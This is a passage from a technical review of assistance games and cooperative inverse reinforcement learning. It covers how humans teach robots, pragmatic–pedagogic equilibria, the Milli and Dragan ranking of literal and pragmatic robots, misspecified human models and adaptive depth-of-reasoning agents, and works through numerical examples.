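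Even a sound test of nested beliefs measures something different from depth in cooperative inference. In the stories, a model has to keep track of who saw what. A level-2 teacher has to pick the best example by predicting how a learner will interpret it, given what he expects of her. A model could fail questions about four layers of belief and still teach well, since the first two levels bring most of the gain in small problems like the two toys. A more direct test would give models the 16 guessing games or the three faces, with unfamiliar numbers and words, and estimate depth from their choices, as researchers do with people.

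## How do fixed points arise when a robot must help as well as learn?

In the models so far, an example succeeds if the learner draws the right conclusion from it. A robot that helps someone cook must also act on its conclusions. Each of the cook's actions both advances the meal and gives the robot information, and the value of that information depends on what the robot will do next. This makes the fixed point harder to compute, because the value of being understood is also unknown.

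### Assistance games

The standard model of this situation comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward from her behaviour, assuming she pursues it efficiently. It identifies two flaws in using this method to build helpful robots. If the person wants coffee, a robot that adopted her reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get it. People also don't pursue their reward efficiently when they are teaching. They explain steps, point out where the spare coffee is, and let the robot try.

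In an assistance game, a human and a robot share one reward function. The game specifies the world states s, the actions available to each player, the probability of each next state, and the possible objectives θ. The reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and the objective, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The game begins with a draw of θ from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At every step both players see the state and each other's actions, and both try to maximise the expected total of discounted rewards. In teaching terms, θ is the hypothesis and the human's actions are the data.

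The reward has no term for teaching or learning, so the human has a reason to teach only because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both of them. The model therefore doesn't cover cases where the human and robot want different things. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) needed a different kind of game for a drone-racing coach, because the learner wants to fly well now and the coach wants her to fly well later without help.

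### Why an expert can be a poor partner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to show that acting optimally in isolation can be a mistake. A person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely.

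An expert who considers only her own move makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she makes two staples. The robot assumes she considered only her own move, so it infers that θ is below 0.5. The average of those values is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, it would have made 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on her own move, she could have gained 4.1 on the robot's move.

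The same comparison for other values shows that she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's best replies stay the same when she does this, so the two strategies form a fixed point. In this game the average total rises only slightly, from 69 to 69.3, because the change affects just a tenth or so of the possible values of θ.

In a larger simulation, a human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot then had to collect rewards alone. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a human who chose her route partly to inform the robot visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the informative routes than after the expert ones. It did best when it expected a moderately noisy human. A robot that expected random behaviour learned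 nothing from the route, and one that expected perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same route.

### Planning as one agent

To choose well, the human has to consider what the robot believes, and the robot has to consider what she expects it to believe, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this regress by letting the two agree on a strategy before the human learns θ.

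A single coordinator who sees only what the robot sees can plan for both the human and the robot. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human takes the action the rule assigns to her θ. Because the coordinator chose the rule, it knows how likely her action was under each θ and can update its belief by Bayes' rule. Since the coordinator can't see θ, its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which many algorithms exist. The best joint strategy needs to track only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, however long the history.

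This is much easier than the general problem of two agents with private information, but the reduction has two drawbacks. The coordinator has to consider every rule the human could follow, and the number of rules is the number of her actions raised to the power of the number of objectives. The reduction also assumes that somebody can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is impossible with a real person. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a game where the human's actions can serve purely as messages. The pair learn optimally if they use the same code for those messages, but can do arbitrarily badly otherwise.

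### The pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced the prior agreement with a model of how people choose, taken from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's work on teaching. The model has four equations, in which b is the robot's current belief about θ, and Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) is the team's expected total reward if the human takes action a_H and the robot takes action a_R.

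The first equation describes the human:

π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

The human usually picks actions with a high Q, and β sets how reliably she does so. The model assumes she sees the robot's action before choosing her own and can work out what the robot believes. Her mistakes about the robot's belief count as part of the noise in her choices.

The second is the robot's inference:

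b′(θ) ∝ π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ).

This is Bayes' rule, with the probability of the human's noisy choice as the likelihood. The robot is pragmatic because π already reflects how the human expects her action to affect the robot's belief.

The third gives the robot's action, which is the a_R that maximises

Σ b(θ) π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ),

where the sum runs over all objectives and human actions. The robot isn't noisy, but it has to average over what it doesn't know.

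The fourth equation defines Q itself:

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)].

The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next step, where a prime marks the next state, belief or action. This definition is circular because the updated belief b′ depends on the human's policy, her policy depends on Q, and Q depends on b′.

The solver works backwards from the end of the task. At the last step, Q is just the reward because nothing follows. At each earlier step, for every state, belief and robot action, the solver must find a Q value for each combination of human action and objective. These values determine a human policy, which determines a belief update, which must lead back to the same values. Once the solver has found them, it picks the robot's action and moves one step earlier.

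A small example reduces this to one equation. Suppose a person wants a room either warm or cool, and the robot starts undecided about which. She first closes or opens the window, and the right choice earns 0.1. The robot then sets a dial anywhere from 0 (cool) to 1 (warm), and this earns 1 minus the squared distance between the dial and the setting she wants. The robot's best setting is the probability it assigns to her wanting warmth.

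Let p be the probability that she makes the right choice at the window. After seeing it, the robot believes in her true goal with probability p, and after the wrong choice with probability 1 − p. The right choice is therefore worth 0.1 + [1 − (1 − p)²] − [1 − p²] more than the wrong one, which simplifies to 2p − 0.9. So p has to satisfy

log(p / (1 − p)) = β (2p − 0.9).

If she ignores the robot, the right-hand side is just 0.1β. The two cases compare as follows:

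| β | p if she ignores the robot | Expected payoff | p at the fixed point | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.996 | 1.095 |

The highest possible payoff is 1.1. At β = 5, p is 0.85 for a human who responds to a robot that takes her literally, and 0.98 at the next level of reasoning. At β = 1, her choices are too noisy for the robot to learn much, so she has little reason to teach. The model does not guarantee a unique fixed point, and at β = 5 the equation also has solutions with p below one half.

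Pure teaching is the special case in which the payoff is the logarithm of the robot's belief in the true goal and the window has no other effect. The human would then choose each action in proportion to that belief raised to the power β. This is the speaker's rule in the Rational Speech Act model, with β in place of α, and setting β = 1 gives cooperative inference. In an assistance game, by contrast, information is valuable only to the extent that it improves what the robot does. If the dial were broken, the human would have no reason to signal, and at β = 5 her p would fall back to 0.62.

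Fisac and colleagues cite experiments by Shafto and colleagues as evidence that people are good at finding such equilibria. But those experiments don't show whether people reach the fixed point or reason only one level deep, so this is the weakest part of the case that the model describes real people.

### ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tested the equilibrium in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. The team earns a reward only if it makes the dish the human has in mind, and she can't name it.

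In one scenario she wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning expects her to act as if it already knew the recipe, and it never works out what she wants. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, so it switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both runs, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret those actions differently.

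They then computed how often the team would succeed with four recipes and a robot that considered them all equally likely:

| Human's rationality | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These 2017 results are for a matched pair, since Fisac and colleagues simulated the humans from the same model that the robot assumed. They don't show how real people would behave. Both players also change between the second and third columns. The human ignores the robot's inferences in the second and teaches in the third, so the gain can't be attributed to the robot's interpretation alone. The small gain at β = 1 fits the room example, where a very noisy human also had little to gain from teaching.

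### Removing the human's rules from the search

The coordinator's long list of rules made all but the smallest games unsolvable. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduces an algorithm that doesn't need the list. A plan for the robot specifies its next action and how it will continue after each possible human action. The human knows θ, so once the plan is fixed she can calculate the value of each of her actions. The algorithm therefore considers only her best response to each plan, instead of every possible rule. The number of options at each step falls from |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| to |A_R|, where the bars mean "number of". Malik and colleagues prove that, for a rational human, this still finds the best joint strategy.

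They timed the method on a cooking task with two ingredients, where each player can prepare either ingredient or nothing. The human has 27 possible rules with three recipes and 729 with six.

| Recipes | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

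The method also works with a noisy human, as long as her choices depend on the values of her actions. These values depend on the robot's plan instead of its belief, so there is no circular equation to solve. But the best plan can differ from the fixed point of Fisac and colleagues. In the room example at β = 1, the best plan sets the dial 0.89 of the way towards the goal her choice suggests, although the robot's belief in that goal is only 0.71. This overreaction gives her more reason to choose the right window and raises the payoff from 0.81 to 0.83. It works only if she knows the robot will stick to the plan.

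In larger games, the solutions used some surprising signals. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). She starts with tomatoes if she wants soup, since the sandwich doesn't need them, and does nothing at first if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here any ingredient she prepared might confuse the robot. The optimal pair always made the right dish, while the pair using inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

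Malik and colleagues also let the robot misjudge how rational the human was. Success averaged above 90 per cent when the human taught, even if she was noisy. When she didn't teach, it dropped to about 70 per cent if she was rational and about 40 per cent if she was noisy.

### Fixing the human and solving for the robot

Exact planning is infeasible for tasks with a realistic number of goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a game in which an assistant that can't see the design helps someone build a house in Minecraft. There are more than 10^400 possible designs and over 20,000 possible actions, although most actions are unavailable at any given moment. The reward is 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

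Laidlaw and colleagues made the problem manageable by fixing a model of the human and looking only for the assistant's best response to it. The simulated human reacts to the building as it changes, but doesn't choose new signals as the assistant gets better at reading them. The result is therefore not guaranteed to be a fixed point.

Even this half was hard for a standard reinforcement-learning method, which learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses about the design were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one.

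The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half of them with an expert human assistant. A model that roughly follows the noisy-choice rule predicted their actions far worse than one that imitated the recordings, with an average surprise of 12.2 against 1.9 when people built alone. The noisy-choice model also built much faster than people do. This is evidence against noisy rationality as a description of people in this task, though the model had learned to build alone, with no one to teach. With some planning added, the imitation model built at close to human speed, and its average surprise stayed low, at 2.0.

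With this last model as the human, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the expert built 3 per cent. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert, and needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since it would often respond to someone breaking one misplaced block by removing others with the same fault. An assistant can therefore learn from recordings to interpret people's actions well enough to help, without anyone computing an equilibrium.

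### Reaching a joint strategy by repetition

Repeated play is another way to avoid needing prior agreement. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human has a new preference in every round. She acts, and the assistant responds after seeing her action but not her preference. Both then receive the reward. The benchmark is the fixed pair of strategies that would have earned the most over all rounds.

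The human's algorithm works out a good joint strategy and follows her half of it, rarely changing it. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action, which learns by trial and error what response works best. Her strategy has to stay stable so that the assistant can catch up, and when she changes it, the assistant has to adapt quickly.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the benchmark. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP, which complexity theorists generally expect to be false. The shortfall per round from that level shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) after T rounds, so cutting it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two share a code for announcing changes of strategy, they need about 100 times as many. The assistant needs to know very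 little about the game, but the human has to run a demanding planning algorithm. The theorem therefore applies more naturally to two machines than to a person and a machine.

### When one round is enough

A human and robot with only a few moves can't wait for thousands of rounds. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which a single round of mutual reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy. They start with a human who acts as if alone and a literal robot that interprets her actions on that assumption. A pedagogic human then responds to the literal robot, and a pragmatic robot interprets the pedagogic human's actions. The pedagogic human and pragmatic robot correspond to a level-1 teacher and learner.

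The example is a block-building game. Two blocks are already in place. The human adds one block, then the robot adds another, and each can go either at the side or on top. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side, while Goal B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

A perfectly rational human acting alone always starts at the side for A. For B either placement is equally good, so she picks each half the time. If the literal robot's prior belief in A is b and it sees a block at the side, its new belief is

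b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

When b is below 1/3, this stays below 1/2, so the robot guesses B and puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and puts its own at the side. Either move produces shape B, so a human who wants A cannot get it. Making her more rational doesn't help, because she is already perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

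The pedagogic human breaks the tie under B. She expects the literal robot to be slightly noisy, but less likely to make a mistake when it is certain. A block on top makes it certain of B, so she strictly prefers the top under B, while still preferring the side under A. The pragmatic robot accounts for this, so when it sees a block at the side it becomes certain of A, whatever it believed before.

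The theorem covers games that Lazarski and Fisac call action-separable, which meet two conditions. First, no action that is best for the pedagogic human under one goal may also be best under another. Second, signalling the goal with any of these best actions must leave the team able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block game meets both conditions, but the paperclip game doesn't, because it has infinitely many values of θ and only three human actions.

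Under the first condition, a perfectly rational human's action identifies her goal, so the robot becomes certain of it after one step. Under the second, the robot can then earn everything a fully informed team could earn. No pair of strategies can do better than that for any goal, so this pair is optimal. Because the players share one reward and the pair is already optimal, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The strategies are therefore also an equilibrium, and further levels of reasoning cannot improve on them.

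The speed comes from perfect rationality. The two-toy example would also finish in one round if the teacher always sent the best datum, since she would always use the light to convey the toy that lights up. The result weakens quickly with noisier humans. Suppose the robot's prior belief in A is 0.1 and the pedagogic human expects a literal robot with a rationality of 1. Her own rationality, β, has to be above about 10 before a block at the side makes A more likely than not. If she expects a literal robot with a rationality of 10, her β has to be about 370,000, because such a robot makes so few mistakes that she has almost no reason to prefer one placement over the other. If she expects no mistakes at all, both placements are equally good for her, and the robot learns nothing from her choice.

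The experiments are calculations in the same block game, with different priors and levels of rationality and no human participants. As β rises, the literal robot's belief levels off at 2b / (1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approaches certainty. The calculations confirm the formulas but don't test whether people would use the signal. If someone who wants B happens to start at the side, which is also a good move, the pragmatic robot would build the wrong shape.

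Lazarski and Fisac use "corrigible" to mean that the human can get any of her possible goals through her own actions, whatever the robot believed at first. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system accepts correction or shutdown. The theorem doesn't cover that meaning, or goals missing from the robot's list. Their algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable and, if so, returns the signals, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. They leave to later work the games in which one action is best for several goals and the robot would need more than one step to tell those goals apart.

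## What happens when human and robot reason at different depths?

Solutions to assistance games assume that the robot knows how the person chooses her actions. In practice, it has to guess whether she is teaching or just doing the task. In 2019, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved that wrongly assuming she isn't teaching does less harm than wrongly assuming she is. When they tested both assumptions on human demonstrations, the robot that assumed no teaching did at least as well as the other, even with people who were trying to teach.

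### Ranking the four pairs

The theorem pairs a literal human (one who acts as if alone) or a pedagogic one with a literal or pragmatic robot, in the same senses as in the block-building game. Write U(human, robot) for the expected payoff, which the two share. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The proof needs one line for each inequality:

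1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her.
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so no other robot does better with her.

The second and fourth pairs are the two ways the robot can misjudge the human. A robot that takes a teacher too literally does at least as well as one that assumes a human is teaching when they are not.

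The shared payoff is essential because the first and third lines are about the robot's choice and the second is about the human's. If their payoffs differed, a gain for her could be a loss for the robot. The proof also assumes that the robot best-responds, that the human at least improves on literal behaviour, and that the levels are adjacent, so each party responds to the level just below its own.

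The two-toy example meets these conditions if the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the true hypothesis. This payoff is zero if he is certain of the truth and negative otherwise. If he knows the teacher's strategy, he maximizes his expected payoff by reporting his Bayesian belief, so that report is a best response. A literal teacher or learner is at level 0, and a pedagogic teacher or pragmatic learner is at level 1.

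| Teacher | Learner | Average log-probability of the truth | Equivalent constant probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 | −0.313 | 0.73 |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | −0.340 | 0.71 |
| Level 0 | Level 0 | −0.477 | 0.62 |
| Level 0 | Level 1 | −0.514 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the literal teacher always shows the squeak for h1, and the learner gives h1 a probability of 4/5. For h2, she shows the squeak half the time, and he gives h2 a probability of only 1/5. The other half of the time she shows the light, and he is certain of h2. The average log probability he gives the true hypothesis is ½ [log 4/5 + ½ log 1/5], or −0.514.

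Deeper learners do worse with this teacher. A level-10 learner gives h2 a probability of only 1/23 after the squeak and scores −0.81. Every learner from level 6 upwards would do better to ignore the data and leave its belief at 50:50, which scores −0.69. The score falls without limit as depth increases, but slowly, roughly as a quarter of the logarithm of the depth. A learner at the fixed point rules out h2 completely after the squeak, so it receives an infinite penalty if h2 is true.

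The cooperative index puts the last two pairs in the opposite order. With a literal teacher, it is 0.667 for the literal learner and 0.70 for the level-1 learner, and it approaches 0.75 as the learner reasons more deeply. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because reporting a Bayesian belief doesn't maximize the index. The index is linear in the probability the learner gives the true hypothesis, so a learner who thinks h1 is twice as likely as h2 would score highest by reporting h1 with certainty. Overestimating how much the teacher is teaching moves the learner towards that answer. The choice between the two measures depends on how harmful a confident mistake is.

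### What the ranking leaves open

The human's improvement isn't guaranteed if she chooses noisily. In the earlier example with the nearly useless datum d3, the level-1 teacher's overuse of d3 lowers the literal learner's log score from −0.305 to −0.434, so the second line of the proof fails. That line holds for any teacher who always sends the datum with the highest payoff.

The order can also fail when the levels aren't adjacent. In the two-toy example, a level-1 teacher does better with a literal learner than with any learner at level 4 or deeper. The score is −0.340 with a literal learner and −0.347 with a level-4 learner. So a robot that correctly expects teaching can still do worse than a literal one if it overestimates how deeply the human reasons.

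The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gains and losses. In the table, the pragmatic learner gains 0.027 over the literal one if the teacher is pedagogic and loses 0.037 if she isn't. He does better on average only if more than about 57 per cent of teachers are pedagogic. In a game with larger gains, a much smaller share of pedagogic teachers would be enough. The ranking therefore identifies the safer assumption, which isn't always the one with the higher average payoff.

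Studies with artificial teachers support the top of the ranking. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), a tutor learned to avoid demonstrations that fit two goals, and learners with this tutor benefited from pragmatic inference. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) scores learners by multiplying their accuracy at inferring goals by their accuracy at reaching them. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a pragmatic learner with a pedagogic teacher scored 0.62, while a literal learner with a naive teacher scored 0.15. The designers built both the teachers and the learners, so these results don't show how well a pragmatic learner would do with people.

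### The experiment with human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested this with the tile-colour demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from people who were teaching and from people who were just doing the task. The three colours allowed eight possible reward functions. The robot started by assigning equal probability to all eight, observed a demonstration, and then guessed the most probable one.

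The literal robot assumed that people usually take actions with a high long-term reward. The pragmatic robot assumed that they also get a bonus for every increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. The weight on this bonus and the amount of noise came from an earlier study that fit the model to human demonstrations.

From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

1. the literal robot with people who were teaching
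2. the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching
3. the literal robot with people who were just doing the task
4. the pragmatic robot with people who were just doing the task

The theorem predicts the opposite order for the first two. The difference between them wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that pragmatic inference is harmful when people teach. But the pragmatic robot got no measurable benefit in the situation it was built for. Of the two mistakes, the pragmatic robot's was significantly worse, as the theorem predicts.

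The pragmatic robot did beat the literal one with simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem had to lie in how real people differ from the model. Some people who were asked to teach may not have done so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach.

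Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In a second model, each person switches between pedagogic and literal behaviour from one action to the next. An even mixture fitted the group as a whole best, and when every simulated person followed it, the pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time. Accuracy again fell to 90 per cent when each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted one real participant, so differences between people reduced accuracy more than the average amount of literal behaviour did.

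Both simulations lower the pragmatic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, too little to put it below the literal robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is less sensitive to these departures. That seems right for this task, but the task uses only one kind of grid and one model of teaching, and a better account of how people demonstrate things could change the result.

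### Better prediction, worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot's guesses about the reward function by giving it a more accurate model of people, the action-by-action mixture, but the guesses did not improve. Adding even 1 per cent of literal behaviour to the pedagogic model did make it much better at predicting what the teaching group did, probably because the pure pedagogic model assigns almost zero probability to some of their actions.

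They show how this can happen using nine observations, two goals and three possible behaviours. Two models assign a probability to each behaviour under each goal.

| Behaviour | Seen under goal 1 | Seen under goal 2 | Model A (goal 1, goal 2) | Model B (goal 1, goal 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 times | never | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| x2 | once | 2 times | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| x3 | never | 4 times | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

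Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine observations four times as probable as Model B does. To infer goals, a robot with either model starts from even odds. Both models identify the goal with certainty from x1 or x3, so only the three cases of x2 matter. Model A gives the true goal a probability of 1/2 each time, and the product is 1/8, or 0.125. Model B gives it 1/3 once and 2/3 twice, and the product is 4/27, or 0.148. The model that predicts worse infers better. (The published proof has an extra factor of 2/3 for Model B, which would reverse the result.)

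However, this example depends on the even starting odds. Goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, and Model B's mistake about x2 happens to compensate for the even prior. If the robot starts by giving goal 2 a probability of 2/3, Model A scores 0.148 and Model B scores 0.128. With the right prior, no model can beat the true one on average. But when both models are wrong, the one that predicts behavior better can still be worse at inferring goals. For example, a model might accurately predict how long people pause before each move, which has nothing to do with their goal, and still be wrong about which moves they make for which goal.

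Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, worked out when a better model does help. Suppose that a robot picks the reward parameters that make a person's actions most probable under its model. They prove that

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × relative entropy between the person's true behaviour and the model,

averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c comes from their main assumption, which is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla.

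Without that assumption, a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the robot's inference. Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that with certain goals she is far more likely than the model predicts to take almost exactly the actions the robot observed. The squared error can then exceed half of its largest possible value. They consider such a person unlikely, because the construction has to target the specific actions in the data.

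They also tested the idea on a game in which players land a spacecraft and the robot has to infer the landing pad's position. The ten players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot's estimates improved as its model of the player changed from a near-perfect pilot to one trained to imitate these players. The demonstrations in this test came from a single model imitating all ten players pooled together, which removes the individual differences that hurt the pragmatic robot.

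The two results are compatible because the bound only limits the error. A better model lowers that limit, but a particular improvement can still increase the error within it. The assumption about curvature is also less natural for a teacher, who may choose an action because it contrasts with what she would do for another goal.

A literal robot also does badly when its model of the person is wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that assuming the wrong kind of behaviour did far more harm than the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a nearby reward because she can't see a bigger one further away, and a robot that assumes she plans ahead will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better. So the theorem's ranking doesn't make the literal robot safe in general, because it compares two assumptions about teaching and the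 person may break both.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) makes a similar comparison for robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the robot concludes that she chose the worst option available and becomes confident that she wants the opposite of what she does want. Some errors do much less damage than others, so a designer who can't avoid error can favour the milder ones. Having the robot treat people as literal applies the same policy to errors about how deeply they reason.

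### Keeping several depths in mind

A robot can give both assumptions some probability instead of committing to one. In the two-toy example, suppose a learner thinks the teacher is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. The learner then expects a teacher conveying h2 to show the squeak with probability 3/8, the average of 1/2 and 1/4, so after the squeak the learner gives h2 a probability of 3/11.

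| Learner | Score with a level-1 teacher | Score with a literal teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.313 | −0.514 | −0.413 |
| Literal | −0.340 | −0.477 | −0.409 |
| Undecided | −0.322 | −0.484 | −0.403 |

If both kinds of teacher are equally common, the undecided learner does best on average. He gets most of the benefit of pragmatic inference, and with a literal teacher he does only 0.007 worse than the literal learner.

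He learns very little about the teacher's depth from one demonstration, though. If he sees only the squeak, he lowers the probability that she is at level 1 from 50 to 45 per cent, and if he sees only the light, he raises it from 50 to 60. A squeak could mean a simple toy or a careless teacher, and he can't tell which unless he later finds out which toy it was.

Research on language has tested this approach with a different unknown. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, imagine a guide who tells a mushroom forager what to pick. The guide's horizon is the number of choices that she expects the forager to make using her advice. If she is thinking only of the patch in front of them, "take the spotted red one" is good advice. If the forager will go on alone to many other patches, a general description such as "blue ones are bad" is more useful. With a horizon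 of H, the value of a remark is

(1/H) × its value now + (1 − 1/H) × its average value in future.

A pragmatic listener works backwards from a remark to the rewards that would have made it worth saying, so he needs to know the speaker's horizon H, the number of choices the speaker has in mind. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) simulated a speaker who was thinking only of the present and a listener who assumed a horizon of up to ten choices. When the listener assumed too long a horizon, he read general lessons into remarks about one patch and did worse than a literal listener. Milli and Dragan warned about another form of this mistake. The remedy was for the listener to give six horizons from 1 to 10 equal prior probability and infer the horizon and the rewards together.

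Sumers and colleagues report that joint inference reduces the risk, and that their pragmatic listener recovered people's reward functions in an online experiment. This is more encouraging than the grid experiment, but the people chose from a fixed set of instructions and descriptions, which gave them fewer ways to depart from the model. The 2021 review *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* suggests that robots could start by inferring whether a partner is trying to be informative at all. As Milli and Dragan's failed repair shows, all these methods are limited because a distribution over depths helps only if the person's behaviour is close to one of the models in it.

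### Estimating a partner's depth

A robot that interacts repeatedly with a person can estimate how deeply she reasons from her past actions. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, using pairs of agents built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. In their simplest game, both agents choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ.

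Suppose both have just chosen A. A depth-0 agent expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B. A depth-1 agent expects a depth-0 partner to switch, so it stays. A depth-2 agent expects a depth-1 partner to stay, so it switches. Agents one level apart therefore succeed. Two agents at the same depth, or at depths 0 and 2, keep making the same move. (In the numbering used for teachers and learners, the level-k learner already responds to the level-k teacher, so being one level apart here corresponds to being at the same level there.)

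The adaptive agent models its partner at each of the three reasoning depths and compares each model's predictions with what the partner does. One version, Follow-the-Leader, uses the model with the fewest wrong predictions so far. The other, Hedge, picks a model at random according to weights, and multiplies a model's weight by about 0.37 after each wrong prediction. If only one model predicts correctly in the first round, its chance of being picked rises from 33 to 58 per cent.

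| Pair | Points out of 75 | Steps to cook and deliver a soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depths, not one level apart | 0 | 84–100 |
| Fixed depths, one level apart | 75 | 44–51 |
| Follow-the-Leader with a fixed partner | 70–75 | 44–52 |
| Hedge with a fixed partner | 70–73 | 46–58 |
| Two Follow-the-Leader agents | 0 | 51 |
| Two Hedge agents | 68 | 51 |

Both versions, Follow-the-Leader and Hedge, soon adjusted to a partner with a fixed reasoning depth. Two Follow-the-Leader agents failed completely at the simple game because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. The randomness in Hedge broke this deadlock. This matters for robots that work with people, since people adapt too.

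Depth mattered less when there were more ways to succeed. With three options instead of two and more random choices, mismatched pairs scored 41 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74. In the cooking task, the adaptive agents also worked with programs that weren't language models, needing 48 and 49 steps on average. A standard agent trained by reinforcement learning needed 49.

None of the partners were people, and both players knew the goal, so every wrong prediction was evidence about how deeply the partner reasoned. A robot in an assistance game does not know the goal, so a surprising action could mean that the person reasons differently or that she wants something else.

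### Making the robot easier to teach

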